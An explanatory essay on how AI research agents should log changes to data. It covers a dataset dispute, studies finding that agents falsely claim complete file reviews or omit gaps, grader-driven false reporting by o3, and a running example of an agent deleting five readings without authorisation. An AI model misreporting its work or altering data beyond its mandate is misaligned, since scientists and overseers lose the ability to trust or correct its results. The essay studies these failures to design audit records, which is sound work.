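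The authors did not reply to Davis, so in June 2024 he wrote to the editor, who suggested a letter to the journal. While revising the letter after peer review, he looked at the dataset again and found plausible numbers in place of the zeros. The authors kept the file in a personal OneDrive account, where they could change it at any time. The journal's policy said that authors were "expected" to maintain a version of their data, but the journal did not host the data or check that they did.

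The dispute then shifted from the analysis to the history of the file. The publisher, Wiley, first wanted the editor to publish an expression of concern but later changed its mind. The senior author conceded that the paper was flawed but denied misconduct, and asked Davis to withdraw the letter. The editor eventually offered to publish the letter if Davis removed the sentence saying the authors had modified the dataset. He refused, and the letter had still not appeared when he wrote his account.

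The new numbers may have been a legitimate correction. The published results would stand if the zeros were an error only in the shared copy, but would be wrong if the authors had used the zeros in the analysis. A reader with only the current file cannot tell which happened. The same would be true if an agent "repaired" a shared table for a scientist after a critic complained about it. One reader of the post pointed out that figshare, a public data repository, keeps the original when authors upload a new version. If the authors had deposited their data there, Davis could have rerun the analysis on both versions, and the editor would have had no reason to negotiate over whether the file had changed.

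## What an agent should log without being asked

A log or a saved version can settle a dispute like Davis's only if someone made it before the dispute began. Agents could make such records as they work, but they often provide little that would help a reader check the data, and many of their reports describe work they did not do.

### What three research assistants delivered

Brueckner and colleagues gave 20 research prompts, in fields from oncology to seismology, to K-Dense BYOK, the assistant whose recorder compares folders, and to two commercial platforms, Claude Science from Anthropic and Biomni Lab from Phylo. Each platform received each prompt as a single message with no follow-up. A program then checked each resulting folder for items that help someone repeat or audit the work. A language model, Grok 4.5, also scored every folder for scientific quality and for research execution, which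 covers how well a reader can regenerate and trace the results.

| | K-Dense BYOK | Claude Science | Biomni Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of files with checksums | Rarely | Never | Never |
| Record of the software environment | All 20 prompts | Never | Never |
| Command that regenerates the results | Most prompts | Never | A few prompts |
| Scientific quality (% of points) | 86.0 | 74.8 | 64.9 |
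| Research execution (% of points) | 64.5 | 26.0 | 38.3 |

K-Dense BYOK and Claude Science both ran Claude Opus 4.8, so the software around the model probably explains most of the difference between their files. For example, K-Dense BYOK sets up a Python environment in every project, so the agent can easily list the installed libraries.

K-Dense designed, ran and scored the comparison, and the judge could tell from the files which platform had made them. The scores therefore deserve less trust than the first three rows, which record only whether an item was present. K-Dense also examined only the delivered folders. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Science keeps a record inside the application of the code behind each figure, the language version and every installed package. A scientist using Claude Science may therefore have a record that a colleague who receives the folder does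 not.

A folder could contain all three items and still not show that the five readings were deleted, because the checksum and the command would both apply to the 995-row table.

### Reports of work that the agent did not do

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether agents truthfully report which files they have read. Each of its five tasks asked an agent to review a folder of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each model's context window, so an agent had no technical need to skip any. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

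The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient test, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (68%). In 409 of those runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap. Agents disclosed the gap in only 152 (20% of the 774), although they had been asked to explain how they scoped the review.

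Among incomplete reviews, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in 66%, so a test for false statements alone would have made it seem far more honest than it was.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. A scientist faces a similar risk if an agent checks only the first 200 readings but reports that all 1,000 look normal.

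These rates probably exceed those in everyday work. The researchers made the folders large and scattered the evidence because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. A language model also classified the reports, though it was given a mechanically generated list of the files each agent had missed.

### Why a brief mention is not enough

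Agents' reports often omit much that the agents can supply when asked. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned facts from the records of 37 software repairs into 4,799 questions, such as which test scripts the agent had created and what each one did. A language model answering from the agent's reports alone earned 52.0% of the available marks, compared with 92.7% when it had the full record. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly.

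Many of the questions concern details that no supervisor needs, but the gap was still 36 points on the questions that two other models independently rated as relevant to supervision. It was 35 points at the end of repairs that had passed hidden tests.

Two people examined a sample of the facts that readers could not recover, and estimated that 55% to 59% were mentioned in the report but without enough detail. Adding a bare mention to a report did not measurably help readers answer the questions, whereas adding evidence raised their scores by 19 points. If the agent in the running example writes that it "cleaned up invalid rows", it has mentioned the deletion, but the scientist can't tell which rows are gone or how that affected the mean.

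Other agents depend on these reports too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when work spans several sessions, an agent starting a new one relies on earlier records to learn what was done. If the first agent reports only that it repaired a script, the next agent will treat 995 rows as the complete table.

### What existing rules require

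Drug regulators have dealt with altered records for decades. The US rule for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires a time-stamped audit trail for records that FDA regulations cover. Changes must not obscure earlier entries, and the trail must be kept as long as the record. Under this rule, an agent could replace −40 with a blank if the −40 stayed readable. Part 11 does not require a reason for each change.

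Regulators also use the acronym ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Later versions add qualities such as completeness and traceability. The 995-row table fails on completeness, and also on originality if nobody kept the first version.

Annex 11 of the European Union's rules for manufacturing medicines covers computer systems. Under the 2011 version, the reason for changing or deleting relevant data should be documented. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* invited comments on a revised Annex 11, a revised chapter on documentation and a new Annex 22 on AI. According to GMP Insiders' *2025 EU GMP Draft Updates*, the draft documentation chapter would formally define an audit trail, raw data and ALCOA++, an extended version of the ALCOA principles.

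None of these revisions was final when last reported. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* states that Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, after about 1,300 comments, and that the European Medicines Agency expected a final text by the end of the year. Annex 11 seems to be further behind, since GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* lists about 2,900 comments on it that still needed detailed review. The draft of Annex 22 would bar language models from uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, which would rule out an agent that edits release measurements. This exclusion may change, because GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing it and planned a workshop on it for summer 2026.

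The EU's AI Act is broader but less specific. As Zhao explains, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, but it does not specify which records would prove a particular claim. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

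The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general coding agent does not qualify for this exemption merely because a scientist uses it. But Article 12 probably does not apply to the running example, because cleaning a table of laboratory readings is not normally a high-risk use.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 should supply more detail on logging. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that it had reached the final-draft stage and that its European companion, EN 18229-1, was open for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970 as designed for use with a risk management system. According to the German engineering association VDE, EN 18229-1 covers how developers use risk management to identify the events worth logging. A developer who never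 thought of deleted rows as a risk might therefore follow both standards without logging deletions.

### What researchers have proposed

Scientific journals mostly ask whether authors used AI. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, objects that the answer does not show which choices the AI shaped, and proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers, which routinely name the language model but almost never record which of its suggestions the researchers accepted, rejected or revised.

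Binkyte and colleagues call their package of settings, prompts, outputs and human edits an AI "research object". A one-page inspection card summarises its contents and records what the authors verified themselves.

Yin and colleagues set five minimum requirements for scientific agents:

1. Give every important object, such as a table or a claim, its own identifier and a hash or reference to its contents.
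2. Record each step that turns one object into another, with the tool and its parameters.
3. Attach every evaluation to the object it judges.
4. Link each claim to its evidence.
5. Keep human interventions and rejected candidates in the log.

The table compares four of these schemes on the details a scientist would need about the deletion. It leaves out Article 12, which specifies none of those details for ordinary high-risk systems.

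| Detail | 21 CFR Part 11 | ALCOA | AI research object | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the data | Yes | Yes | Not required | By hash or reference |
| Who acted and when | Yes | Yes | Model and version | Yes |
| Reason | No | No | If the conversation contains it | Not required |
| Approval | Limits on access only | No | Human edits | Yes |
| Effect on the result | No | No | No | Partly, through linked claims |
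| Rejected alternatives | No | No | If the conversation contains them | Yes |

The older rules are strongest on the history of the data because they rely on the person who made a change to explain it later. An agent's session may end minutes after a deletion, and a new session would have to reconstruct the reason from whatever the first one saved.

### A minimal change record

A change record is the entry an agent writes to disclose one alteration. Combining the schemes gives the record eight fields, which are filled in for the five readings in the table. The reading numbers are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

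| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| File and checksums | readings.csv, 3f9a before and b71c after | System |
| Rows or values affected | Deleted 5 of 1,000 rows: readings 412 to 416, each −40.0 | System |
| Command | 10:42:15, python clean.py (script hash c2d7) | System |
| Reason | The chart's logarithmic axis cannot show negative values. The readings may be sensor faults, but I have not checked. | Agent |
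| Authorised by | Nobody. The request was to make the report run. | System |
| Effect on the result | Mean from 19.7 to 20.0, standard error from 0.14 to 0.03 | System, by computing both |
| Alternatives | An ordinary linear axis would show all 1,000 readings. Not tried. | Agent |
| How to undo | Copy backup/readings_3f9a.csv over readings.csv | System |

The scientist can see from this that the five faulty readings came in a row, which suggests that a cable briefly came loose. Scattered faulty readings would suggest a different cause. The entry on alternatives shows that the agent could have repaired the chart without deleting anything.

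The log includes a field for an action's effect because an accurate record of the action can still leave its meaning unclear. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe one such case, in which a substitution of climate data was logged correctly. Alnasir also wants records to connect a model's decision to its downstream consequence.

Harnesses often ask the user to approve a command, so an agent should be careful about what it logs as authorisation. In Zhao's invented email case, a user confirms one message in the agent's chat window, but the firm's authorisation server holds no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the confirmation does not satisfy the firm's policy. By the same standard, a scientist who clicks "allow" for "python clean.py" has approved running a script but may not know that it deletes data. A proper approval would specify the table's checksum and the five rows. *Auditable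 Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes broader interaction logs for nanoparticle experiments, meant to show who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action.

The full record can stay in the log. The agent's summary needs one sentence from it:

"I deleted five of the 1,000 readings (numbers 412 to 416, all −40.0) to make the report run, without checking whether they were real. Deleting them raised the mean from 19.7 to 20.0. The original table is in the backup folder."

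### What the agent should write and what the system should record

The last column of the record shows who should log each item, based on who can know it. A program outside the model can observe commands, files and times, so the agent doesn't need to report them. Brueckner and colleagues argue that a record the agent could write is not evidence about the agent.

Only the agent can record its reasons and doubts, and it has to do so when it acts. In K-Dense BYOK's notebook, each entry can include a level of confidence, a later observation can support or refute a hypothesis, and a corrected entry stays in place, struck through. Electronic notebooks have been slow to spread in academic laboratories, partly because they add to people's work. The extra work need not stop an agent from keeping one, since the software can require it to write an entry before it takes a step.

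Both the system and the agent should record discarded analyses. If an agent tests 20 sensors for drift and reports one, the system can record that 20 tests ran, but a reader may not recognise them as a single search when they are mixed in with 500 other commands. The agent should state that it ran 20 tests and explain why it chose the one it reported. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) proposes a similar entry for experiments under AI control, listing the goal, evidence, candidate actions, uncertainty, chosen action, outcome and any human override.

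The stated reason is still only the agent's account. A model may delete the rows because that is the quickest way to clear an error, and then blame sensor faults. The scientist should test the stated reason, here by inspecting the cable.

### Records that nobody reads

Sources disagree on how much to log. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, recommends logging everything and has agents end each session with a list of completed work, decisions with their rationale, and changed files. *Beyond FAIR Data* says it is impractical for human scientists to explain every turn of a knob and recommends that they record only consequential choices.

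The two positions are compatible if the log is complete and the summary is selective, since a full log is easy to store but scientists have limited attention for reading it. Xu and colleagues found that the full text shown in the terminal was about four times as long as the agents' reports, yet a model reading all of it recovered only 73.6% of the facts. Yin and colleagues suggest that reviewers query the log instead, for example to find every claim without evidence.

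A selective summary needs a threshold for what to include. The International Science Council (2026) wants disclosure to distinguish minor assistance from contributions that replace a researcher's decisions. A workable rule for data would be to always mention changes to raw data, exclusions, substituted methods or sources, and anything that changes a reported number by more than rounding. Converted line endings would be recorded only in the log.

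Small changes can add up, however. Forty edits that each raise the mean by 0.01 could all fall below a threshold and together move it by 0.4, more than the deletion did. The Pharmaceutical Online column describes a similar problem with an AI tool that rated manufacturing incidents. Staff approved each rating because it looked reasonable. Only a comparison covering several months revealed that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high risk, because its training data came from a different kind of plant. The system should also compare the data at the start and end of the session and report the total effect.

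### Private data and cost

A change record that includes old values can expose private information. If the five readings were patients' blood results, the log would contain medical data that the scientist may have removed from the table to protect the patients' privacy. The log can instead hold row identifiers and hashes computed with a secret random string, while the values stay in a protected copy. The laboratory can then also honour a patient's request for deletion, because erasing the protected value doesn't break a hash-chained log.

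A hash lets an outside reader confirm that a value matches, but not judge whether excluding it was sensible. Binkyte and colleagues hashed their transcripts but released the settings and the structure of the workflow, so a reader can inspect part of the process. For the five readings, the laboratory could likewise publish the number of exclusions, the rule behind them and the effect on the mean without revealing any individual value.

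The text of the record is short, at roughly a hundred words per change. Storing the earlier version and computing the effect take more resources, since computing the effect requires running the analysis on both versions. A laboratory with very large files might save only the altered parts. If a second run is impractical, the agent should write "effect not computed" so that the scientist knows the effect is unknown.

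Reports can improve without getting longer. Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at the same total length, and readers' scores rose by about eight points. Most of the gap remained, so some of the missing detail will have to come from the log.

### False accounts and training models to admit faults

An agent that misreports its work in a summary could do the same in a change record, but the fields that the system fills in make false entries easier to detect. A false reason such as "removed duplicates" would conflict with the rows listed in the same record. A program can also keep a session open until the summary includes every data file whose checksum changed, although it can't verify that the explanation is honest.

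Asking agents specific questions may also help. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested answered detailed questions about their work well. In the overclaiming study, agents that were asked in general terms how they had scoped incomplete reviews mostly gave misleading accounts. The two studies used different tasks, so the wording of the questions may not explain the difference. Still, a harness could easily end every session by asking the agent which rows it removed and which planned steps it skipped, then compare the answers with the system's record.

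Training is the more ambitious remedy. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI traced false claims by its model o3 about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews in the overclaiming study. Nobody can tell how much the training helped without a version that lacked it, but it clearly did not solve the problem for long reviews.

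One likely reason is that a report admitting a gap can look worse to a grader than one claiming complete success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that an evaluator who credits a claimed accomplishment without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work, and that training on such feedback may reinforce false reporting. A grader that also received the system's half of the change record could mark down a summary that omitted the deletion of the five readings and reward one that admitted it.
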